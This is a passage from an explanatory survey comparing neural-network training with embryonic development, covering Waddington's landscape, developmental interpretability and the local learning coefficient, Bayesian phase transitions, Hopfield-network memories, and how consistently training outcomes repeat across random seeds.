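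The best test for a shifting mixture uses inputs on which the strategies disagree, such as those with the swapped labels. Midway through the change, a single set of mixture weights should reproduce the model's predictions on all of these inputs. No single set would fit if one strategy were gradually turning into another. Passing this test would not rule out a discontinuity, because a mixture can also shift abruptly. The test is much harder to run on a large language model, because researchers would first have to work out what each strategy predicts.

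## Waddington's landscape applied to training, from 2023

Interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. In 2023, researchers including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet proposed a branch of it called developmental interpretability, named after developmental biology. They hoped to explain a finished network by the steps that formed it, as an embryologist explains an adult body. Their working hypothesis was that much of a network's structure forms in sudden transitions, so a record of those transitions would help explain the whole network.

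*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the aim more broadly as finding measurable signs during training that help explain how complex behavior arises. This aim would make sense even if Waddington's landscape were wrong about embryos. The landscape is a stronger claim because it implies that development follows shared paths, forks at definite points and recovers from small disturbances.

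### Memories that split like cell lineages

A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, stores patterns as attractors, so a network that starts from a damaged copy of a stored pattern moves step by step to the original. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews how biologists have used these networks to model cell differentiation, with cell types as the stored patterns.

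In those models, the stored patterns stay fixed while the state of the network moves. Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, instead followed the stored patterns as they formed during training. Their network learned to name handwritten digits from 200 examples. It had 100 memories, each a picture the same size as the digits. Gradient descent adjusted these pictures, along with labels for how strongly each memory counts for or against each digit. The score for a digit is

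score = g(Σ label × (overlap ÷ T)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the memories, overlap measures how well a memory matches the input, and g squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. Negative overlaps count as zero. T is a scale factor called the temperature. The exponent n determines how strongly the best match dominates. If one memory's scaled overlap is 1 and another's is 0.8, the second contributes 51% as much as the first when n = 3, but only 0.1% as much when n = 30.

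With n = 30, all the memories soon looked like a 1. By about epoch 900 they had become a blend, typically of 1 and 9. Some then went back to 1, while others became a blend of 4, 7 and 9 and later split again. Memories that ended as 3s and 5s looked identical until about epoch 1,800. Boukacem and colleagues identify the blends with saddles. The order of learning was similar from run to run, with 1, 4 and 9 early and 0 and 2 last.

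With n = 3, the memories spread toward all the digits at about the same time. Around epoch 370 the network began to recognize some examples of almost every digit, and the finished memories were mixtures of many digits.

The runs with n = 30 match Waddington's drawing well if each memory is treated as a ball and all the balls share one surface. Memories with the same destination follow the same path, while memories that end as different digits share earlier states and then separate at a few definite points. The number of memories stays at 100 throughout, so none divides as a cell does.

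Boukacem and colleagues also mathematically analysed a reduced network with two memories and two digits, varying n. At low and high n, the memories could approach either of two blends before splitting, depending on where they started. At intermediate n, there was only one blend. The extra blends appeared and disappeared through fold bifurcations.

This suggests that starting conditions should matter least at intermediate n. The researchers tested the idea by training 100 memories on 1s, 7s and 9s, starting them near either a 1 or a 7. At a high enough temperature, the starting digit strongly influenced the final mix at low and high n, but at intermediate n both starts gave a balance of 1s and 7s. Canalization in this network is therefore measurable and occurs over a particular range of n. The researchers found that range using the mathematics of bifurcations, and could not have found it from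 Waddington's drawing.

The researchers also trained networks at different temperatures with n = 25. As the temperature rose, the finished networks lost digits in roughly the reverse of the order in which such networks learn them, until only 1 was left. Boukacem and colleagues compare this to stem cells that biologists can hold in an intermediate state with the right mix of signals. The comparison is suggestive, but they did not derive either case from the other.

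### Measuring degeneracy

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) cite Waddington and Thom for the idea that degeneracy in a potential can make a system develop in stages. They look for this in networks using the local learning coefficient (λ), a quantity from singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for models in which many parameter settings compute the same function.

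Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as ε does:

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) ÷ V(ε)], for very small ε

If halving ε also halves the volume, λ is 1. With two parameters, for example:

| Loss near the minimum | Volume left after halving ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 50% | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | 71% | 1/2 |
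| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 71% | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 84% | 1/4 |

Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. The steepness of the rise doesn't change λ. The region where 100w₁² + w₂² is below a given threshold is smaller than the one where w₁² + w₂² is, but both areas shrink in proportion to the threshold. In the two-parameter network described earlier, λ is 1/2 at every solution, because the loss is flat along the curve ab = 1 and rises quadratically away from it.

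Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues instead start at a checkpoint and take a random walk that favours low loss and keeps pulling back toward the start. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

where nβ is a constant, about 22 for their language model. If many nearby settings have low loss, the average rises little and the estimate is low.

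The definition applies only at a local minimum, and a mid-training checkpoint is usually not at one, so the walk could move downhill. With a strong enough pull toward its starting point, the estimates were stable throughout training, but Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining why is an open problem.

### Five stages in a small transformer

The language model had two layers, 3 million parameters and 50,000 steps of training. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at successive checkpoints, smoothed the curve and marked a boundary wherever it levelled off. This gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behavior and structure that coincided with them:

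| Stage | Steps | What changed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow the current one | Its predictions came within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for this strategy |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens | Loss on these sequences fell relative to other text, and erasing information about position began to do harm |
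| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token began to form | Attention to the previous token rose in two first-layer heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed | Attention to earlier matches rose in two second-layer heads, and in-context learning improved |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | |

The method's main advantage is that researchers can use it without any prior idea of what the model will learn. In a second model, a 50,000-parameter transformer trained on regression problems, the method found four boundaries, while standard measures of curvature revealed only one of them.

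The match between stages and abilities is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The researchers chose what to measure in each stage, and a long enough list of measurements would probably include something that changed in any given interval. The stage boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, smoothing and the cut-off for calling the curve level. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism had begun to work together during LM2, before their attention patterns changed, so the boundary before LM3 marks only when the change became visible in attention.

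These stages also differ from Piaget's. The curve is level at the boundaries and changes during the stages, so each "stage" is closer to what Piaget would have called a transition.

### Tokens as cells

*Embryology of a Language Model* is about the same model. In it, Wang and colleagues treat tokens as cells and susceptibilities as gene expression. They interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that an attention head helps to predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that the head hinders the prediction. They plot the tokens using UMAP, a method designed to keep points with similar profiles close together.

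The resulting shape was long and thin, and they named its ends and sides after parts of an animal's body. It was thin because one direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation at step 900 and 95.2% at the end of training. A token's position along this direction depends on its average susceptibility, so most of the variation is in whether the heads as a whole promote or suppress the token. A single number could describe this without anatomical terms.

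The second direction accounted for only 2.6% of the variation at the end. It separated word endings from the repeated sequences that induction heads predict. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, its share of the variation among tokens in repeated sequences rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, and the shape grew visibly thicker as the induction heads formed. Researchers already knew about these heads, so this result is mainly a check that the method works.

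The researchers call the newly discovered group of spaces and line breaks the spacing fin. Its tokens follow other spaces, and tokens farther out along the fin follow longer runs, in one case 665 spaces. The average susceptibilities also changed with the length of the run, which confirms the pattern without relying on the plot. The model seems to count spaces, though nobody has worked out how. The fin may be large because of how this model splits text, which produces many separate spaces.

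UMAP can distort large distances and create false clusters. Wang and colleagues varied its main setting, the number of neighbours it considers for each point, from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and rejected any feature that did not appear at every setting. The fin passed this test, but it is not visible in a plot of the three directions with the most variation. It looks prominent in the UMAP plot even though the differences that separate it are within the remaining 1.6% of the variation.

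All four seeds ended with a fin, but a group of spacing tokens broke away from the main body during training in only two of them. The final form was therefore more consistent across runs than the route to it. Waddington's idea of homeorhesis would lead one to expect a consistent route as well. The four checkpoints in the main plots came from the stages that Hoogland and colleagues had found, so the plots are not independent evidence for those stages.

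### A fixed surface or a changing one

Ordinary training is more like Waddington's drawing of a ball rolling downhill than like catastrophe theory, in which the surface changes. The loss landscape stays the same as long as the data, architecture and task do, so a plateau can end without a valley disappearing.

This also applies to the Hopfield networks. Boukacem and colleagues found bifurcations that occur as n varies, but n stays constant within a run. The bifurcations separate one training set-up from another, and no fold occurs when the memories split.

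The loss surface over some of a network's parameters can change as the other parameters change, even though the surface over all of them stays fixed. In the two-parameter network, the loss as a function of a alone has its lowest point at a = 1/b and a curvature of b². As b rises from 0.1 to 1, the lowest point moves from a = 10 to a = 1 and the curvature grows from 0.01 to 1.

Boukacem and colleagues make a similar point about the memories in their model. Each memory moves on a surface that changes as the other memories and the labels change, and the researchers liken this to Waddington's drawing of the landscape from underneath. The comparison is reasonable, but standard catastrophe theory also requires control parameters that change much more slowly than the state. In the two-parameter network, a and b change at similar speeds and each affects the other.

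Hoogland and colleagues raise a related possibility to explain why their estimates work away from a minimum. The network might be at a resting point of some other potential, which shifts as training proceeds. If so, training would be much closer to Thom's theory, but nobody has identified such a potential.

Some experiments change the loss landscape during a run. Achille and colleagues did so by switching from blurred to clear images. But they switched all at once, so the experiment does not show what happens when the landscape changes gradually.

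### Sample size as a control parameter

Singular learning theory has true sudden transitions, but they occur in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It spreads probability over all of them and updates this distribution, called the posterior, as examples arrive. For a region of parameter space, Watanabe's theory gives a quantity called the free energy. Leaving out smaller terms, it is

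F = nL + λ log n

where n is now the number of training examples, L is the lowest loss in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest F dominates.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 2, while region B has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 10. B fits the data better, but A is more degenerate:

| Examples (n) | F for A | F for B | Favoured region |
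|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | A |
| 5,000 | 517.0 | 535.2 | A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 | B |

The two are equal when 0.01n = 8 log n, which happens near n = 7,100. With 6,500 examples, A is about 190 times as probable as B, but with 7,700, B is about 220 times as probable as A. Sample size therefore acts as a control parameter, since a gradual increase in n produces a sudden change in the outcome.

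This switch still differs from the fold described earlier, because both regions exist throughout and only the balance of probability between them changes. It also has no hysteresis. The posterior depends on the data and the prior but not on the order of the examples, so removing examples would reverse the switch at the same value of n.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of learning in a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. The network's parameters assign each input an arrow in a plane, and at many points where the loss has zero slope, the arrow tips form a regular polygon. A hexagon has a lower loss than a pentagon (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher λ (8.5 against 7). The theory predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to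 hexagon at about 600 examples, and in sampling it switched between 600 and 700.

The researchers also trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 examples. The loss plateaued at levels that matched the known arrangements, and the estimated λ rose as the loss fell from one plateau to the next. But they never saw a run go from pentagon to hexagon, even though the hexagon has higher posterior probability with that much data.

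Gradient descent need not follow the Bayesian sequence, for two reasons. First, the theory's control parameter, n, stayed at 1,000 in these runs while the number of steps increased. Second, a training run is at one point at a time and responds to the slope there. If a high ridge separates A from B, a run can stay in A however much lower B's free energy is. Training on fresh examples at every step would remove the first reason but not the second.

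Chen, Lau and colleagues propose a weaker link, in which every sudden transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. Mingard and colleagues found that training and random sampling reach a given function about equally often, which gives some further reason to connect training with Bayesian learning. But that result concerns the functions training ends with, not the states it passes through.

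In the usual Bayesian sequence, λ rises as data accumulate, but in the transformers the estimate of λ fell during LM3 and late in the training of the regression model. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, though the theory does not yet explain when or why it should happen.

### Changing the surface through the data

In an embryo, signalling chemicals called morphogens steer cells toward particular fates. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) compare training data to these signals and use susceptibilities to decide which data to change. In their first experiment, they chose tokens that their measurements linked to the induction heads, changed how much those tokens counted toward the loss, and trained four models at each setting. Giving the tokens almost no weight prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them two or four times their normal weight made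 the heads form sooner. This shows that the susceptibilities identify the right tokens. It is weaker evidence about landscapes, because on any theory a model would be unlikely to learn to continue repeated sequences if doing so barely lowered its loss.

The second experiment is more informative. A transformer was trained to classify whether strings of parentheses were properly nested, but the training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each kind in the wrong order. The model could therefore fit every training example either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind. The left-out strings show which rule a model has learned, since a model that checks nesting scores near 1 on them and one that counts scores near 0.

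Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, then added similar strings to the data. They trained 100 models on each version:

| Training data | Average score on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With strings chosen to raise λ for nesting | 0.004 |
| With strings chosen to raise λ for counting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the models in the predicted direction, even though the two rules agree on every added string. In the first case, measurements confirmed that λ rose for nesting and hardly changed for counting. In the second, λ fell for both rules, but more for nesting, so the prediction came true for a reason other than the intended one. The experiment does not prove that λ caused the shift, because the added strings might also make one rule easier for gradient descent to find early in training.

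Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their reasoning relies on the hypothesis that gradient descent favours the same solutions as the posterior. They also made every change before training began, so each change produced a different surface, but that surface stayed fixed during training. In their stem-cell experiments, Sáez and colleagues also varied the timing of the signals, and a brief signal had different effects from a long one. A comparable test on networks would change the data partway through a training run, at a moment chosen using the measurements.

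## How far training outcomes repeat across random seeds

To test whether training is canalized, a researcher has to choose a disturbance, a moment to apply it and an outcome to compare. The disturbance might be a new seed, a different data order or a tiny change to one parameter.

Two runs can match in some ways and not in others. They compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, even if their weights differ. They can also have equal accuracy while answering individual questions differently, or learn skills in the same order but at different times.

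### Different weights, same function

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 units has 512! (512 × 511 × … × 1) equivalent arrangements, or about 10^1,166. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) compares this with the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is at most about 10^82. Two runs with different seeds will therefore almost never end with the same weights, even if they learn the same function.

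Researchers often compare runs by their loss barrier instead. They move in a straight line from one run's weights to the other's and record how far the loss rises:

barrier = highest loss on the line − average loss of the two runs

For example, suppose the two-parameter network described earlier gains a second hidden unit. It now multiplies its input by a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and its loss is ½(1 − a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)². Run A ends up using only the first unit, and run B only the second:

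| | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ | a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Run B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.125, although both runs compute the same function. Swapping B's two units makes it identical to A, and the barrier disappears.

Ainsworth and colleagues wrote algorithms that search for the best way to reorder one network's units. After reordering, two independently trained image classifiers had no barrier between them on small colour photographs, though a barrier remained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The researchers also constructed solutions that no reordering could connect. Whether a barrier remains therefore depends on the solutions gradient descent finds as well as on the architecture.

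Networks have other symmetries too. In the original two-parameter network, a = 2, b = 0.5 and a = 0.5, b = 2 give the same function, but the loss halfway between them is 0.158. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, used rotations and rescalings as well as reordering, and transformed both networks instead of only one. The barrier fell almost to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and was small for models with billions. Their method adjusts the transformations to lower the loss along the line, but doesn't change the function either network computes, so the low-loss path does connect networks equivalent to the originals. Networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual examples.

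### Early and late disturbances

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used barriers to find when a run becomes committed to one region of the loss landscape. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders. They then measured the barrier in error rate instead of loss, and called the network stable if the error rate rose by less than 2 percentage points.

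In all but the smallest network, copies made at the start of training were unstable, and the networks on the line between them did no better than guessing. A 20-layer network became stable after 3% of its training on small photographs, and a 50-layer network after 20% of its training on ImageNet. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, but giving some of them a full-length training run made no difference. The result fits Waddington's idea that valleys grow steeper as development goes on.

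Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, gave both copies the same data order and changed the weights of one copy once. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to cause a barrier at the end. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, only a change about 10% as large as the starting weights produced any barrier.

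Reordering the units did not lower these barriers, and the copies' internal activity also differed. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions. This is plausible, but they did not try the wider set of symmetries that Li and Shen used. The distance between copies did not grow exponentially, as it would in a simple chaotic system. Longer training did not always make models more stable. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT models on new tasks, those pretrained longest were sometimes the most sensitive.

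Language models can also be sensitive to tiny weight changes well after training starts. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps and disturbed its weights by about one part in 100,000 at various points. When they disturbed the weights at step 2,000 and trained for 200 more steps, the model's top choice for the next token changed in 35.7% of cases. On one test, 28 of 200 answers changed, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same disturbance at step 4,000 changed none of those answers. The most sensitive checkpoint varied by seed, falling at steps 1,500 and 3,500 in two other seeds.

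The loss hardly changed because many of the altered choices were near-ties. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and a disturbance swaps them, its top choice changes. But the loss rises or falls by only 0.03 nats, depending on which token is correct, and such changes largely cancel over many tokens.

Liu and colleagues found that disturbing the optimizer's running averages of past gradients had about as much effect as disturbing the weights, so a checkpoint's weights alone do not determine how sensitive it is. When they continued training an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters, disturbances changed its top choice in only about 2.3% of cases but changed about a third of the texts it wrote. Damping the small model's updates during sensitive periods made it more robust, cutting the disagreement to 0.83%, but raised the loss by 0.11 nats.

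Late disturbances can do more harm than early ones. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) reports that runs often recovered from disturbances 10–30% of the way through training but often collapsed irreversibly after disturbances at 70–90%. Runs have little time to recover from a late disturbance. An early one can thus change which solution a run reaches without making that solution worse.

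### How a network forgets its starting weights

Robustness also depends on the training recipe. Das, Beneventano and colleagues varied the scale of an image classifier's starting weights 25-fold in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026). With plain stochastic gradient descent and a low learning rate, every network fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly reduced the gap.

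Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, cut the gap to 4.3 points. Well-tuned stochastic gradient descent eliminated it. The tuning included a higher learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

The two-parameter network shows how weight decay can erase the effects of the start. Without it, and with very small steps, a² − b² never changes. Weight decay of strength λ adds −λa to the rate of change of a and −λb to that of b, which gives

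d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²)

With λ = 0.1, the difference halves about every 3.5 units of time. The influence of the network's initialization therefore fades, even though the data have not changed.

### Fifty runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studies how seeds affect language models. It adds 45 runs to five existing Pythia runs, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

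Most runs of the same size reached similar accuracy and developed on a similar schedule. Information about language built up mainly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and most gains on tests came between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers also used summary statistics of the weights to sort the checkpoints into five states, which almost all runs passed through in the same order. The exceptions were two seeds at 410 million parameters, which had sudden spikes in loss, fell back to earlier states and ended with unusually low accuracy.

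All the runs also used the same learning-rate schedule, and their internal representations changed at a rate that roughly followed it. Some of the similarity in timing may therefore come from the schedule rather than from properties the networks share.

The runs agreed less about individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

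Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models all favoured the same wrong answers. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. If each question has four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5% of questions. Two runs with similar accuracy can therefore disagree on more than a third of the questions.

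Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten seeds at each size using the full set of probabilities the models gave to possible next tokens. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models make identical predictions. They found four phases:

| Steps | What the models were doing | Agreement between seeds |
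|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Giving all tokens similar probabilities | Hardly changed |
| 16–256 | Learning how common each token is | Rose sharply |
| 256–2,000 | Starting to use context | Fell sharply |
| 2,000 onward | Using context more, as induction heads formed | Rose slowly in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, even while the predictions of runs with different seeds were becoming less alike. This can happen if one run first learns to use context for verbs and another for nouns, because both then predict text better than before but improve on different words.

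The smallest models never reconverged and ended about as different as they had begun. At the end of training, predictions were most similar across seeds for common tokens and function words such as "the", while predictions for rare tokens were less similar than before training. Fehlauer and colleagues tested the models on only 4,662 tokens of English text, and they acknowledge that gradually increasing the learning rate at the start may have affected the early phases.

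### The order and timing of skills

The order of learning is more consistent than its timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) compared three seeds at each of six model sizes. The step at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but the models still learned easy tasks before hard ones. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) changed the order of the data instead, and the models went through the same phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

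*What do Language Models Learn and When?* compared different model families by the order in which their models first reached a fixed accuracy on 91 tasks. The average rank correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. The agreement disappeared when the researchers instead recorded when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. Much of the shared order may therefore reflect how hard each task is.

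When tasks are equally hard, the order in which a model learns them can depend on the seed. Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits, each from a different set of three input bits. The models learned the bits in different orders with different seeds. With some seeds, the smaller Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to do so with all ten seeds.

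### Outcomes with two peaks

Some outcomes fall into two groups across seeds, with few runs in between. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs did well and others did badly.

They also trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. The English rule moves the main auxiliary, so "The unicorn that can swim does move" becomes "Does the unicorn that can swim move?" A rule based only on word order would move "can" instead. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the English rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were individually more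 consistent, but their results still varied between runs, with most scoring 100% and some scoring 0%.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of existing language models and retrained them on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds. When questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of a half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not relearned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher. For both the grammar and multiple-choice tests, the distribution of results across seeds still had two peaks when the researchers used a continuous measure of loss, so a cut-off in the scoring did not create them. The distribution of training loss had only one peak.

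These results resemble the fork in Waddington's landscape more closely than a smooth spread of scores would, because the runs reach distinct end states and the seed influences which one each run reaches.

Larger models trained from scratch can also vary. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. It reports that accuracy on some tests varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed, while perplexity was fairly stable. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight runs with an ordinary recipe reached a perplexity of 19.0 to 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Evidence from still larger models is scarce. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, but its intermediate checkpoints were not public.

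### Canalization or shared data

Biologists also measure canalization by disturbing a system. *The Influence of Canalization on the Robustness of Boolean Networks* (2016) describes the Derrida value, which measures how a disturbance spreads through a simulated network of genes that are either on or off. If switching one gene changes fewer than one gene on average at the next step, small disturbances tend to die out. Kwok and colleagues ran closely similar experiments on image classifiers. A change to one weight at the start of training grew into a large difference, so by this standard the classifiers were not canalized at that point.

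Another parallel is hidden variation, which heat exposed in Waddington's flies. The question-forming models behaved alike on their training data, but their outputs on unfamiliar sentences showed which rule each had learned. The parallel is only partial, because heat changes how a fly develops, whereas testing on new sentences reveals a difference that already exists between the trained models.

The word has a separate use in psychiatry, where *Deep CANALs* draws on deep learning to refine a theory that treats mental illness as entrenched patterns of thought and behavior.

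The main objection to calling training canalized is that runs may agree only because they learn from the same data, just as two students can both know that Paris is the capital of France without having similar minds. Much of the evidence fits this objection. Runs with different seeds agree early on, when all the models are learning the same word frequencies, and diverge when two different rules fit the data. Models learn skills in a similar order even across model families, but the order varies between seeds when the parts of a task are equally hard.

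Shared data cannot explain why the same disturbance changes the outcome at one point in a run but not at another, or why the outcome depends on the starting weights under one training recipe but not another, because the data are the same in each comparison. "Canalization" is therefore a reasonable word for the growing stability that Frankle and colleagues measured, provided it refers to a particular disturbance and outcome. Two runs reaching the same loss is not enough to justify the term.

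## Where biological development and training differ

The image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues trained became harder to divert as training went on, much as embryos do as they develop. This similarity does not show that other facts about embryos hold for networks. A difference between embryos and networks invalidates an inference only if the inference depends on what differs, so researchers have to check each difference against the conclusion they want to draw.

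### Inherited programs and random starts

Embryos whose development went badly wrong left no descendants, so when a feature of development is reliable and useful, biologists can ask whether selection preserved it. A randomly initialized network has no ancestors, so researchers cannot explain a plateau or a burst of learning this way. Engineers do keep the training recipes that work, which is a form of selection, but they usually select for the final result, not the intermediate stages.

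An embryo's starting state also contains useful structure. In many species the mother deposits molecules unevenly in the egg, and this prepattern gives cells information about their position. Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, measured what a prepattern contributes in a neural cellular automaton, a grid of simulated cells that together form a picture. Each cell stores a short list of numbers, including its colour, and updates them according to

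new state = old state + f(states of the cell and its eight neighbours)

Here f is a small neural network that all the cells share. Gradient descent adjusts f until applying it repeatedly produces the chosen picture. Training f corresponds to evolution, and running it corresponds to development.

Montero and colleagues trained a second network alongside f to supply a different starting pattern, or prepattern, for each of 20 pictures. During training, each cell skipped about a quarter of its updates at random. The pictures hardly got worse when cells later skipped up to three-quarters of their updates. A comparison system that received a code for the picture during growth, but no prepattern, quickly broke down. Prepatterns alone were not enough, since both systems coped badly with skipped updates if they had trained without them.

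The prepatterns looked like coarse sketches. They did not resemble the finished pictures more closely when the second network had more capacity, so they probably help by starting development on an easier path.

An embryo's reliability may come partly from its egg, and random starting weights provide nothing comparable. Researchers can reduce this difference by changing the starting weights. For example, McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to produce starting weights that seem to have contained reusable parts before any training on a new language.

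### A target in training but not in growth

Gradient descent compares a network's outputs with the desired ones at every step, whereas an embryo has no stated target. Recovery from a disturbance is therefore harder to interpret in a network. If the loss returns to its former level, training may have corrected the error, whereas an embryo recovers through the responses of its own cells. Damaging the network after training has stopped would be a closer comparison, but an ordinary network would stay damaged.

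Some biologists reply that groups of cells do work toward a target. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Growth and Form, and Function* that if a flatworm or an early mammalian embryo is cut in half, each half can form a complete body. Tadpoles with scrambled facial organs also become largely normal frogs, although the organs take unusual paths to their places. These cases show that development can reach the same form from abnormal starting points, but not that cells compare the body with a stored description of it, because a system with a suitable attractor would behave the same way.

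Neural cellular automata are an example, because the target picture is used only to train f, not during growth. In *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics*, Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026) trained 48 of them to grow a lizard, a smiling face or a spider's web from one cell. All succeeded, but some moved away from the target before reaching it. When every cell updated at every step, the error for the smiling face rose above its starting value around steps 10–15 and then fell sharply.

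Sea urchins pass through a larval form that looks nothing like the adult before they mature. A network's overall loss cannot get temporarily worse in a similar way under gradient descent with very small steps and the full data set, because every step lowers the loss. Individual skills can still get worse for a time, as when Saxe and colleagues' network came to treat salmon as partly able to fly.

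Sato and colleagues also sorted the cells by the similarity of their states. In the lizard, groups matched the body, limbs, head and tail by about step 32, and smaller groups later subdivided these regions. This looks like cell differentiation, but the researchers could not determine how the later groups were related to the early ones. The number of groups ranged from over 1,500 to fewer than 50, depending on the cut-off for similarity. The researchers caution that nobody has yet made a valid comparison with real embryos.

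### Structure that comes from data

A frog's egg develops into a frog whether it is in a pond or a laboratory dish, but a randomly initialized transformer can learn English, Finnish or computer code, depending on its training data. If organs always form in the same order, that is evidence about the egg and its genome, but the same pattern in a network's skills may be evidence only about the data.

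A consistent order of learning does not show that the network itself sets that order, because the order could come from the training data. But researchers can separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture by holding the data fixed and changing the architecture. Olsson and colleagues did this when they compared transformers of different depths, and only those with at least two layers suddenly improved at in-context learning.

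### Growth and local signals

Cells divide, die and respond mostly to signals from their surroundings. Most artificial networks keep the same number of parameters throughout training, and backpropagation computes each parameter's gradient by tracing the output error back through the whole network. Developmental results that depend on cell numbers or neighbours therefore don't carry over. For example, frogs and axolotls with too few cells in a limb bud did not develop the toes that normally form last, but an ordinary network has no parts that must wait for enough units to accumulate.

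Some researchers have responded by building networks that grow. Najarro and colleagues' neural developmental programs guide growth through local communication alone. *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) extends the idea to networks that keep reorganizing in response to their activity and experience. These networks started with random connections or none and assembled themselves into ones that could solve control tasks.

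In the earlier programs, only the finished network had to work. A young animal, however, has to find food and avoid danger while its brain is still forming. Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026), in *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, imposed this requirement on simulated animals that had to follow moving stripes or swim toward a light. A small network generated the wiring of each animal's brain from the animal's age and the positions of its neurons, and an evolutionary search selected the best of these small networks.

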